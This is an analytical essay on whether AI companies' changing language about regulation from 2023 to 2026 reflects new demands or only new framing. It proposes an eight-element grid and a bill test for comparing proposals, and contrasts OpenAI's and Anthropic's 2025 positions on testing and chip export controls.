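# New words or new demands? Telling rhetorical reframing from policy change in AI companies' positions

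## How did AI companies' language about regulation change after 2023?

Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable AI models, often called frontier developers, have twice changed the reasons they give governments for the rules they want. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the clearest case. In 2023 its leaders wrote that future AI might threaten humanity's existence. In March 2025 its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote to the White House about prevailing over the Chinese Communist Party. By September 2026 Lehane was quoting a colleague's call for "extreme caution". Observers disagree on whether OpenAI also changed the rules it wants, and the same question applies to its rivals Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

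A company's *frame* is the problem it says a policy would solve, such as catastrophe, competition with China or national security. Its *ask* is the specific rule or government action it requests. A company can change either one without changing the other.

### 2023: existential risk

In *Governance of superintelligence*, a short OpenAI essay dated 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever discussed AI far more powerful than anything then in use. "Given the possibility of existential risk," they wrote, "we can't just be reactive." They compared the technology to nuclear energy and synthetic biology, and expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for it, with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

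The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023, called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

Six days before the essay appeared, Altman had asked a Senate panel for a licensing agency. In the essay, he and his co-authors called for strict oversight only above a high threshold of capability, which no existing model had reached. They wanted developers to be able to build models below that threshold without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They judged the risks of 2023's systems to be about as large as those of other internet technologies.

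### 2025: competition and security

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025 and revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI the same day. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order placed no duties on AI companies. It gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan and required them to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy.

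The White House then asked the public for ideas through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), published on 6 February with a deadline of 15 March and a limit of fifteen pages. Officials wrote in it that Biden's order had hampered innovation with burdensome requirements. But their suggested topics included risks, regulation and safety standards, so companies could still write about danger if they wanted to.

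OpenAI's answer came from Lehane (2025), who put the "dominance" sentence from Trump's order at the top of the first page. He wanted the plan to ensure that "American-led AI prevails over CCP-led AI". The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the fifteen pages, and "safety" appears three times, once in the name of a government institute. Lehane did mention cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but as national security problems on which companies and agencies could cooperate. In a public summary of the proposals, OpenAI (2025) said it wanted to protect "freedom of intelligence" from both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy".

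Lehane was blunter in an interview that same month, reported in Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*. He still used the word "risk" but applied it to something new, saying, "Maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity."

Many other organizations shared OpenAI's concern about China's progress. Just Security, a law and policy journal, found it in nearly every submission it reviewed, including those from research groups and trade associations. Governments were also changing their language. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) noted that the word "safety" does not appear in the G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI, and the American and British AI safety institutes both dropped the word from their names.

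### 2026: a partial return

In a January 2026 essay reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei criticised both the quasi-religious "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 and the turn to opportunity that followed it. He wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". By June, he had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI", naming cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems among the reasons.

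In July, AI company employees used the language of 2023 again, as strongly as before. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on their joint appeal for Washington's help in planning a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, likened an "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. A staff petition is not a company's position, but this one shows that the vocabulary had remained in use inside the companies.

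OpenAI's own shift was clear by September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. The phrase "extreme caution" came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had described the biggest risk as a missed opportunity. Lehane now wrote that no first step would be perfect, but "the greater risk now is waiting too long to take one".

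The return was partial because the language of competition stayed. Lehane still presented safeguards as a foundation for "lasting American leadership" and argued that the United States could not win on capability alone. The three phases also fit OpenAI better than Anthropic. By Amodei's account, Anthropic spent 2025 supporting state laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, then called for further regulation once the dangers had become clearer. Amodei is describing his own record as chief executive, but the course he describes differs from OpenAI's.

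The debate in Washington had also moved. In December 2025 Trump was still promising "dominance across many domains" in his order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Six months later he asked developers to let the government examine powerful models before release. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he added another order and an agreement with the industry, while the vice president praised cooperation over regulation. Members of Congress went further. By 4 December three serious bills on frontier AI had been proposed, which the weekly briefing *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described. That week Altman and Brockman published a call for standards to keep people in control of the future. It included the phrase "as we approach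 superintelligence", and "superintelligence" was also in the title of their 2023 essay.

### The policy instruments

Companies' language about regulation refers to a fairly small set of legal tools. Companies and lawmakers combine these tools in many ways, and small differences in design determine how binding a rule is.

*Pre-release testing* means checking a model for dangerous abilities before its developer deploys it. It can be voluntary or compulsory, and the tester can be the developer, a private organisation or the government. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported that the June 2026 order asked but did not require companies to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even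 before internal use. One likely tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

A model that fails a test can still be released unless someone has *blocking power*, the legal authority to prevent or reverse its release. Amodei compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground aircraft.

*Licensing* goes further than blocking power because a developer needs the government's permission before it builds or releases a model, and the government can withdraw that permission later. If officials do nothing, the developer can release the model under a blocking rule but not under a licensing rule. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model. A policy's label is not a reliable guide to which kind of rule it is. The administration's testing framework is formally a request for previews,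 but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system, and the government had not published the text needed to settle the question.

In an *audit*, an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety procedures or a legal standard. An audit can examine the organisation around a model, whereas a test examines the model itself. It matters a great deal who picks the auditor. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that leading developers agreed to hire their own external auditors by 31 December 2026. One of the California bills that Lehane endorsed in September would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards.

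*Federal preemption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote to his 2025 submission that preemption requires an act of Congress. It can be broad or narrow, permanent or temporary. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft under which preemption would expire after three years. The effect of preemption depends on what replaces the state rules. If Congress overrides them and enacts nothing, companies have fewer duties. But *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. A company that supports preemption may therefore be asking for less regulation or for a different regulator. None of the three December bills would preempt stronger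 state laws.

*Liability* is a developer's legal duty to pay for harm that its model causes. Courts enforce it after the harm occurs, though the prospect of paying large damages may make a company more careful beforehand. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The Senate draft would impose a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable precautions, which would give courts a standard for judging a company's conduct.

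A *safe harbour* protects a company from liability or penalties if it meets stated conditions. OpenAI's 2025 proposal offered one to companies that joined a voluntary federal testing programme. They would receive liability protections, including relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. How well such an arrangement serves the public depends on how demanding the conditions are and how much it reduces the company's legal exposure.

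### Rival readings of the change

Some critics see a reversal. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023, thought Altman "sang an entirely different tune" when he returned to the Senate in May 2025. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) described him as having gone from supporting regulation to actively resisting it. *Star-Spangled AI*, written by David Robusto for the Washington policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had said in January 2025 that the leading developers were backing away from their earlier support for regulation. Robusto was reviewing OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, on which the company based its March submission, and he called the Blueprint one part policy and two parts politics. He liked several of its proposals, but he saw a change in substance as well as patriotic rhetoric.

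Lehane offered a different explanation in March 2025. He told Axios that companies like OpenAI had "gotten pretty comfortable with how we're deploying this stuff in a responsible way", and that the real challenge was to make sure the opportunity was realised. On this account, OpenAI had learned something about its technology and adjusted. In September 2026, Lehane gave the same kind of reason for a shift in the other direction, saying that OpenAI now supported some bills it had not endorsed before because of "the recent jump in capabilities". Amodei explains Anthropic's move from disclosure rules to binding ones in much the same way. The explanation is coherent but hard to check from statements alone, because a company can attribute almost any change of position to a new view of the technology.

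Others doubt that the companies ever wanted binding rules. Marcus wonders whether Altman meant what he told the Senate in 2023, since OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act at the time. If Altman didn't mean it, Marcus's term "about-face" is too generous, because Altman's goals stayed the same while his public statements changed. The newsletter Platformer made a related complaint in *America crafts an AI action plan*, arguing that OpenAI and Meta used the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to justify policies they had already been lobbying for. Its example is the right to train models on copyrighted material, an old commercial request with a new justification, which is little evidence of the companies' views on testing or licensing. The high threshold in OpenAI's 2023 essay is more relevant support for the doubters, because the controls would not have applied to any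 model then on the market. But the doubters still have to explain OpenAI's 2026 call for mandatory federal requirements, which Lehane described as applying to the handful of companies at the frontier, including OpenAI.

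## How can a new description be told from a new demand?

A reader can tell whether the rule OpenAI wanted in 2026 differs from the one it wanted in 2023 by writing down the parts of each and comparing them. This is much easier than establishing whether Altman meant what he said in 2023, which nobody can do from his published statements. A company has *reframed* a proposal if it gives a new reason for it but keeps the legal content the same. It has made a *substantive change* if the new version would require, permit or forbid something different once it became law. A single document can do both, so the reasons need to be compared separately from the rules.

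### Frames and remedies

The usual definition of framing comes from communication studies. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable or memorable. In his account, a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgment and suggest a remedy. In American news coverage during the Cold War, his example, journalists treated a foreign civil war as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as aggressors and recommended American support for the other side.

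Entman also described an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against an imaginary disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option. When the same option was described as one under which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. If a change of description alone can move people's preferences by 50 points, a reader's feeling that a company now wants something new is weak evidence that it does.

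Entman's definition of a frame is a little too wide for comparing regulatory proposals. Suggesting a remedy is one of his four functions of framing, so a frame may already contain the proposal. Checking whether the remedy has legal content separates the two. Lehane's wish in 2025 that "American-led AI prevails over CCP-led AI" recommends an outcome, but no court could enforce it and no agency could check compliance with it, so it is part of the frame. His request that Congress override state rules is a demand, and it would still be one if he had justified it by the risk of extinction.

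### Goals can move without instruments

*Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall, 1993), a political science study of British economic policy from 1970 to 1989, distinguishes a policy's goal, the instrument that serves the goal and the setting of the instrument. If the goal is to relieve poverty among the elderly, the instrument might be an old-age pension and the setting the amount it pays. In AI policy, the goal might be to prevent a catastrophe, the instrument a compulsory test before release, and one setting the number of days the tester gets.

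Hall used these parts to define three sizes of change:

- In a *first-order change*, only the settings move. British governments did this every year when they adjusted the budget.
- In a *second-order change*, the instrument changes as well but the goal stays. In 1976 the Treasury began to control public spending through cash limits, having previously planned it by volume.
- In a *third-order change*, all three parts change. After 1979 Margaret Thatcher's government put inflation ahead of unemployment as its main concern, relied on monetary policy where its predecessors had relied on taxes and spending, and set fixed targets for the growth of the money supply.

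Hall explained in a note that these categories are nested, so each larger change includes the smaller ones. They therefore don't cover a government that announces a new goal but keeps the old instrument at the old setting. AI companies are accused of doing exactly this, so the gap is serious for anyone studying them.

Hall's own history includes something close to the missing case. Monetarism, the theory that the growth of the money supply drives inflation, appealed to Conservatives partly as "a new rationale for many measures which they had long supported", such as lower public spending and weaker trade unions. Thatcher's government then adopted new instruments as well, such as money supply targets, so one change of doctrine came with both old and new demands. An observer would have had to examine each measure separately to tell the old demands from the new.

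The Labour government before Thatcher, by contrast, borrowed an instrument from its opponents without adopting their goal. It experimented with monetary targets in 1976 and 1977, and some analysts concluded that monetarism had begun there. Hall disagreed, calling Labour ministers "unbelieving monetarists" because they still thought they were responsible for unemployment and still believed in managing the economy through the budget.

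Later critics loosened Hall's scheme. *Re-Visiting the New Orthodoxy of Policy Dynamics* (Howlett and Cashore, 2007) separates a policy's ends from its means and divides each into three levels, from abstract ideas down to requirements on the ground. Any of these six parts can change while the others stay the same. The paper cites forestry in the Pacific Northwest of the United States, where formal objectives stayed in place while goals fluctuated, and those objectives eventually forced dramatic changes in logging practice to protect endangered species.

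Ranking changes by how abstract they are can mislead, though. Howlett and Cashore put the choice between mandatory and voluntary guidelines at their lowest level, among the calibrations of an instrument, yet for an AI developer that choice decides whether there is a legal duty. The order of a change is also a weak guide to how it came about. *Ideas and Policy Change*, an article in the journal *Governance*, found similar statistical patterns in budget changes at three levels of aggregation, which suggests a single process where Hall had described several. It seems better to compare companies' proposals by their concrete legal parts than by this ranking.

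### Eight things to write down

The following grid breaks a proposal on frontier AI into eight elements. The company's reasons stay out of it.

| Element | What to write down | Example of a substantive change |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What a developer must, may or must not do | An optional test becomes compulsory |
| Coverage | Which companies and models fall under the rule | A lower threshold brings in models already on the market |
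| Trigger | The event that starts the duty | The duty begins at internal use, where it used to begin at public release |
| Assessor | Who runs the test or audit | CAISI replaces an auditor that the company hired |
| Release decision | Who has the last word on release | An agency gains the power to block a model that fails |
| Penalty | What a company loses if it breaks the rule | A fine replaces bad publicity |
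| State law | Whether the rule overrides state laws, and for how long | A permanent override becomes a three-year one |
| Liability | How the rule affects the duty to pay for harm | Taking part in testing earns a safe harbour |

To compare two statements, a reader fills in the grid for each and looks for cells that differ. If a statement doesn't address an element, the cell stays blank, because a guess about what the company meant would depend on the reader's opinion of the company. For example, someone who trusts OpenAI might assume that "oversight" includes the power to stop a release, while someone who doesn't might assume that it only includes discussing the release.

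Because some elements matter more than others, the number of changed cells does not measure how much a company's position has changed. Raising a fine by a tenth and giving an agency the power to block a model each change one cell. The grid also covers only rules about the safety of frontier models. Companies' other requests to governments, such as the copyright exceptions that Platformer wrote about, would need a different list.

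### The bill test

Grids full of blanks are common, and for those it is useful to also check which actual bills the statement would commit the company to support or oppose. A statement commits a company to support a bill if the company could not oppose the bill without contradicting itself. If the company could take either side on every bill before Congress, the statement shows how the company frames the issue but not what it wants lawmakers to do.

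A company leader who signed the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, for example, could have opposed every AI bill since then by arguing that each was a poor way to reduce the risk of extinction. Amodei's June 2026 call for binding regulation commits him to more, because he could not consistently oppose every binding bill. But he could still oppose any particular one, and readers could not tell from the call alone whether he should prefer the licensing rule in Schiff's MONITOR Act or the blocking power in the September Senate draft. The clearest commitments are endorsements of bills by name, like the ones Lehane gave to several California bills in September.

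The test is imperfect because a bill combines several provisions. A company might want compulsory testing but object to the duty of care in the Senate draft. If it opposed the draft for that reason, it would not have reversed its position on testing. So when a company rejects a bill that seems to match its statements, it is useful to ask which cell of the grid would have to change before the company supported the bill. If the company won't say, or if it names a new cell each time someone fixes the last one, it is reasonable to doubt that it wants the rule.

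### An invented example

Suppose that three companies publish these statements:

- Statement A: "Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. To prevent one, developers must let CAISI test every frontier model before release or pay a fine."
- Statement B: "China is racing to overtake America. To stay ahead, Washington should fine any company that launches a frontier model before CAISI has tested it."
- Statement C: "Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. To prevent one, developers may let CAISI test every frontier model before release."

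The first comparison is of vocabulary. Each different spelling counts as one word, ignoring capital letters. Statement A has 22 different words. Statement C contains 18 of them, all except "must", "or", "pay" and "fine". Statement B contains only seven: "a", "to", "CAISI", "frontier", "model", "before" and "fine".

Statements A and B have the same entry in every cell of the grid. Both make a test by CAISI compulsory for frontier models, tie that duty to release, and punish violations with a fine. Neither gives CAISI the power to block anything, so the company makes the final decision after the test. Neither addresses state law or liability. Statement C differs in three cells: it invites companies to take the test instead of requiring it, applies only when a company chooses to take part, and sets no penalty.

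| Pair | Shared words | Changed elements |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 0 |
| A and C | 18 | 3 |
| B and C | 6 | 3 |

A's vocabulary is much closer to C's than to B's, but A and B have the same legal content, and C's is different. The three changed cells all follow from one decision, to make the test optional, so the exact number of changes matters less than the fact that it isn't zero.

The bill test gives the same result as the grid. If Congress took up a bill that only made CAISI testing compulsory, enforced by a fine, the companies behind A and B would have to support it or contradict themselves. The company behind C could oppose it and say that voluntary testing is enough. It could also be satisfied with the voluntary previews in Trump's June 2026 order. The other two would have to call the order inadequate, one citing catastrophe and the other citing China.

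An invented example shows that the two measures can disagree, but not how often they do in real documents. A and B are also equivalent only as written. If an agency designed the tests with B's reason in mind, it might look hard for weaknesses that foreign spies could exploit and spend little time on loss of control. Whether frames change rules in this way is a separate empirical question.

### Why scores of emphasis can't settle it

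Counting words is a crude method. Thirty years ago, Entman criticised researchers who tally positive and negative terms for treating them all as equally influential and neglecting how prominent each one is. Better measures of emphasis exist now, but they don't measure whether a company's demands have changed.

In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a tool to show how strongly a policy document addresses each of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They interviewed 24 experts, collected 16 survey responses and wrote scoring rubrics with 31 items in all. The safety rubric has seven items, of which testing and evaluation carries the most weight, at 25%.

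The tool compares meanings, so it can match passages that share few words. The researchers split 91 policy documents into 1,854 overlapping passages of about 200 words each. A language model turned each passage and each rubric item's definition into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Two vectors that point in nearly the same direction get a high similarity score. A document's score on each item is the score of its best-matching passage.

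As Carvão and colleagues state, this captures "semantic topical presence rather than legal operative force". It does not distinguish between a provision that promotes something, one that restricts it and one that grants an exemption from it. Voluntary standards can therefore score higher than binding laws. On testing and evaluation, the two highest scores among the 20 safety documents are 64.74 for a voluntary AI management standard from the International Organization for Standardization and 63.85 for the voluntary risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The EU's AI Act, which is binding, gets 58.67. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, get 55.70 and 53.73.

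The scores are reasonable as measures of relevance, which is what Carvão and colleagues set out to measure, because the NIST framework does cover testing more than SB 53 does. But anyone who read them as a ranking of strictness would get the order backwards. The tool would also probably give statements A and C above very similar scores, because both are about testing frontier models.

The scores are not very reliable even for identifying frames, at least the two that matter most in this dispute, safety and national security. The 20 safety documents averaged 53.3 on safety and 54.7 on national security. Much of the overlap comes from cybersecurity, which appears in both rubrics. The researchers then ran the tool on 883 further documents from AGORA, a database of AI policies at Georgetown University, and compared its results with those of two commercial language models. All three sorted similar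 proportions of documents into antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy, and differed mainly over whether a document was about safety or national security. The scores might therefore barely change if a company moved from one of those two frames to the other but kept talking about cyberattacks.

Asking a chatbot for the scores doesn't solve the problem. Carvão and colleagues gave the same rubrics to six commercial models current around January 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot. As a group, they concentrated their scores on a document's most prominent theme. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, the researchers' own tool gave 50.31 for antitrust and 39.24 for industrial policy, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave 100 and 2.5, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking gave 100 and 0. The models also differed a good deal from one another. On the AI provisions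 of the annual US defence bill, DeepSeek's model gave zero for both antitrust and civil rights, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 spread its scores more widely and gave 46 for safety.

The commercial models' scores are also hard to interpret because the prompt put emphasis and legal force on the same scale. It told the models to give 25 for a weak or symbolic mention and 100 for "Central focus, enforceable mandates". If a document gets 60, a reader can't tell whether it contains a modest legal duty or a long discussion with no duty in it. The researchers tested only one prompt, chosen to resemble what a busy policy analyst might type, so their results don't rule out using a language model to fill in the eight-element grid, which is a different task. But the results are a reason not to accept a single number as the answer.

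US federal rulemaking has a similar gap between discussing something and changing it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court. A company could therefore find its arguments discussed throughout a final rule without having changed any of the requirements.

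### Where the grid goes wrong

Vague proposals are the most common problem. The phrase "mandatory national safety requirements", a short summary of Lehane's September 2026 position, fills in part of one cell. By itself, it establishes that there would be a duty, but not who would run the tests or who could stop a release. When a company later fills in the blank cells, readers can easily mistake the added detail for a change of mind. Sometimes the company has changed its mind, but one that moves from a blank to "the developer decides" may have wanted that from the start. A careful reader can record only that the company has now said so.

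Conditions cause a different problem. The safe harbour in OpenAI's 2025 proposal exchanged testing for relief from state rules, so it would be misleading to credit OpenAI with the testing alone. The grid can show this if the reader copies the condition into the cell. If a company once supported compulsory testing outright and now supports it only in exchange for preemption, the requirement cell looks the same but the state-law cell has changed. The grid works less well for conditions outside the law. For example, a company might support licensing once China adopts it too, which is formally support but places no burden on the company as long as China declines.

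OpenAI's chief executive, policy chief, chief scientist and employees have all spoken on these issues, and not always to the same audience. Some of the difference between a 2023 essay by Altman and a 2025 submission by Lehane may therefore come from the author and the audience. The safest comparisons are between documents of the same kind, such as two formal submissions. Where that isn't possible, a written request to a government or a named endorsement of a bill should count for more than an interview. Lobbying and private drafts may contradict all of these, and they need separate treatment.

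The hardest problem is that the circumstances around a proposal change. OpenAI asked for relief from state rules on frontier models in March 2025, and California passed SB 53 later that year. An identically worded request would now remove duties that companies already have, so its practical effect would be different even though every cell of the grid would match.

Advances in technology can also change whom a proposal covers without any change to its text. If the models of 2026 are above the capability threshold in OpenAI's 2023 essay, then a proposal that once covered nobody now covers OpenAI. A company in that position could truthfully say that it had never changed its policy, and its critics could truthfully say that it first supported the rule when the rule required nothing of it. To judge between them, a reader needs to know what the company does once the rule applies to it, especially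 whether it tries to move the threshold.

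## Did companies using the same national security language ask for the same rules in 2025?

The companies asked for different rules, although their requests on testing were more alike than their reputations would suggest. The White House's call for ideas in early 2025 came close to a natural experiment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that all three companies belong to, answered it within eight days of one another and in much the same vocabulary.

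Much of the shared vocabulary came from the government. NITRD, the federal office that collected the answers and posted 10,068 of them, took the word "dominance" from Trump's order to describe the purpose of the plan. Anthropic opened by supporting "America's dominance and leadership" in AI. Google and OpenAI both quoted the order near the start of their answers. Any company that wanted the government to listen had an obvious reason to write this way, so the words are weak evidence of what anyone at these companies believed. The shared language makes the companies' requests easier to compare, because the stated reasons stay roughly constant while the requests vary.

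The companies drew on the same example, DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January. OpenAI treated R1 as a sign that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing", and used this to argue that training on copyrighted works was "a matter of national security". Anthropic had tested R1 and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic concluded that the government needed to be able to test such models quickly.

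### OpenAI offered testing in exchange for legal relief

OpenAI put its proposals on regulation under the heading "Preemption" and justified them by citing competition with China. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year. OpenAI argued that American companies would have to obey whatever passed, while states would find the same laws harder to enforce against Chinese companies. It therefore listed state regulation among China's "strategic advantages", along with China's ability to gather energy and money, and asked the federal government to step in.

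OpenAI's argument would also count against a federal testing law, or any other duty on American developers, because federal rules too are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. To single out state laws, OpenAI had to add that a patchwork of different laws costs more to comply with than one law. That may well be true, but it doesn't depend on whether China has an AI industry.

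OpenAI proposed replacing state rules with a partnership "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would run a single "front door" for AI companies, perhaps by "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI later in 2025. Agencies would set up secure testing sites, coordinate technical standards and check foreign models for back doors. Companies that took part would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, confidentiality for whatever they shared, and the liability protections and relief from state rules that made the scheme a safe harbour. OpenAI gave SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that had failed in 2024, as an example of the kind of rule they would avoid. Lehane said in a Bloomberg interview carried by Insurance Journal that companies should be spared "the state stuff" as part of their reward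 for joining. He expected the states' work to be much worse than a federal version.

OpenAI's proposal leaves unclear how much state law it would preempt. One bullet point offers preemption only to participating companies, and only from rules on the security of frontier models. But OpenAI introduced the whole framework as relief for "the private sector" from all 781 bills, and state bills at the time covered subjects from deepfakes to bias. If the bullet point sets the limit, a company would be exempt from those security rules in return for letting the government look at its models. The broader reading would preempt a large amount of state law, with no binding federal rule to replace it.

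OpenAI also listed principles, including that developers should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be "held accountable when they don't". But none of its proposals would hold a developer accountable for ignoring a safety standard, so the principle is part of the framing rather than a policy demand.

### Anthropic wanted federal capacity first and a duty later

Anthropic (2025), writing a week before OpenAI, wanted the government to be able to assess "any powerful AI system, foreign or domestic" for its uses and misuses in national security. It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the agreements it had signed with companies. It proposed that NIST, which housed the institute, work with defence, intelligence and homeland security officials on a protocol for testing models. It said the government would also need classified computing facilities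 and staff who understood both AI and national security.

All of this is work for the government. Only one sentence proposes a testing duty for developers. In it, Anthropic wrote that it and similar companies "should be required" to test their models for critical national security risks once there is evidence of such risks. Anthropic added that officials first needed the capacity to gather and deliberate about such evidence. It did not say how much evidence would be enough or what would happen to a model that failed.

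Anthropic itself reported "concerning improvements" in the ability of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model, to support aspects of biological weapons development. It found these improvements in its own tests and confirmed them in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes. A reader could reasonably conclude from this that the condition was close to being met, but Anthropic did not draw that conclusion.

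Neither company asked Washington to require testing in 2025. Both wanted voluntary testing through a body in the Commerce Department, faster security clearances and more sharing of threat intelligence. But under OpenAI's plan, a company that let the government test its models would get relief from other rules, while under Anthropic's, the test results might one day justify a new rule.

### Chips: the same rival, opposite adjustments

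The companies disagreed most sharply over an existing regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in its last days to control exports of advanced AI chips worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains the rule's three groups of countries. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with almost no restriction, China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained subject to tight controls, and all other countries faced restrictions between those two levels.

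Countries in the middle group faced a cap on advanced chips. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), buyers there without special approval could acquire the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips in total, or 100,000 if their government signed an agreement to align its export controls with those of the United States. Small orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer needed no licence. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, so in March the companies were writing about a rule that Trump could still change.

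OpenAI wanted to keep the three groups but move most countries into the top one. Any country could qualify if it committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed a fairly low risk of passing chips on. The middle group would shrink to countries with a record of letting controlled technology reach China or its allies. OpenAI also asked the government to "eliminate country caps on compute". Its goal was "winning diffusion", which meant getting as much of the world as possible to build on American technology before Chinese suppliers such as Huawei could equip it. OpenAI described this partly in commercial terms, defining the total addressable market as the entire world except China and its few allies.

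Anthropic wanted tighter controls. Its main target was the H20, a chip Nvidia had introduced in 2024 to sell to China, which existing controls did not cover. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 for initially training a model, but it is very good at generating text. Developers need huge amounts of generated text for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Anthropic called the chip's exemption a loophole and asked Trump to close it.

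Anthropic also asked the administration to reduce the 1,700-chip threshold for the middle group. An order of that size, worth about $40 million, needed no review and did not count against the country's cap. Thirty buyers with one such order each could therefore import roughly 50,000 chips, as many as the entire cap allowed. Anthropic left the new number to the officials who review buyers, because a lower threshold would also hinder legitimate trade. It wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.

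Both companies justified these requests by the need to stay ahead of China. OpenAI worried that countries unable to buy American chips would buy Chinese ones, while Anthropic worried that chips sold to those countries would end up in China. A cap makes the first problem worse and the second smaller, so whether it helps national security depends on how many chips Chinese firms can supply and how many chips smugglers can move into China.

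Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department on 29 April, cited estimates that only about 20% of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips came out of production without defects, and that the newer 910C delivered half the computing power per watt of Nvidia's GB200. If that is right, countries that hit the cap would have had few Chinese chips to turn to, at least for a while. OpenAI's submission contains no comparable figures on how many customers the caps would drive away.

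Anthropic's evidence that export controls had already worked is weaker. The company cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that American developers had been increasing their training compute fivefold a year and Chinese developers only threefold. But the US government introduced its controls on these chips in 2022, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. The Chinese slowdown began in late 2021, so something else must have started it.

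The gap between the two companies was narrower for sales to China itself. OpenAI wrote that the government "could" extend its controls to chips for "large-scale inference and RL training", meaning chips for running models and for reinforcement learning. That is close to a description of the H20, but OpenAI did not name the chip and only suggested the change. Even for the middle group, an official looking for a compromise in March might have combined OpenAI's shorter list of risky countries with Anthropic's stricter conditions for them. Anthropic made that harder in its April comment by asking the administration to preserve the Diffusion Rule and accept only changes that would better limit China's access. Two weeks later the Commerce Department began to rescind the whole rule.

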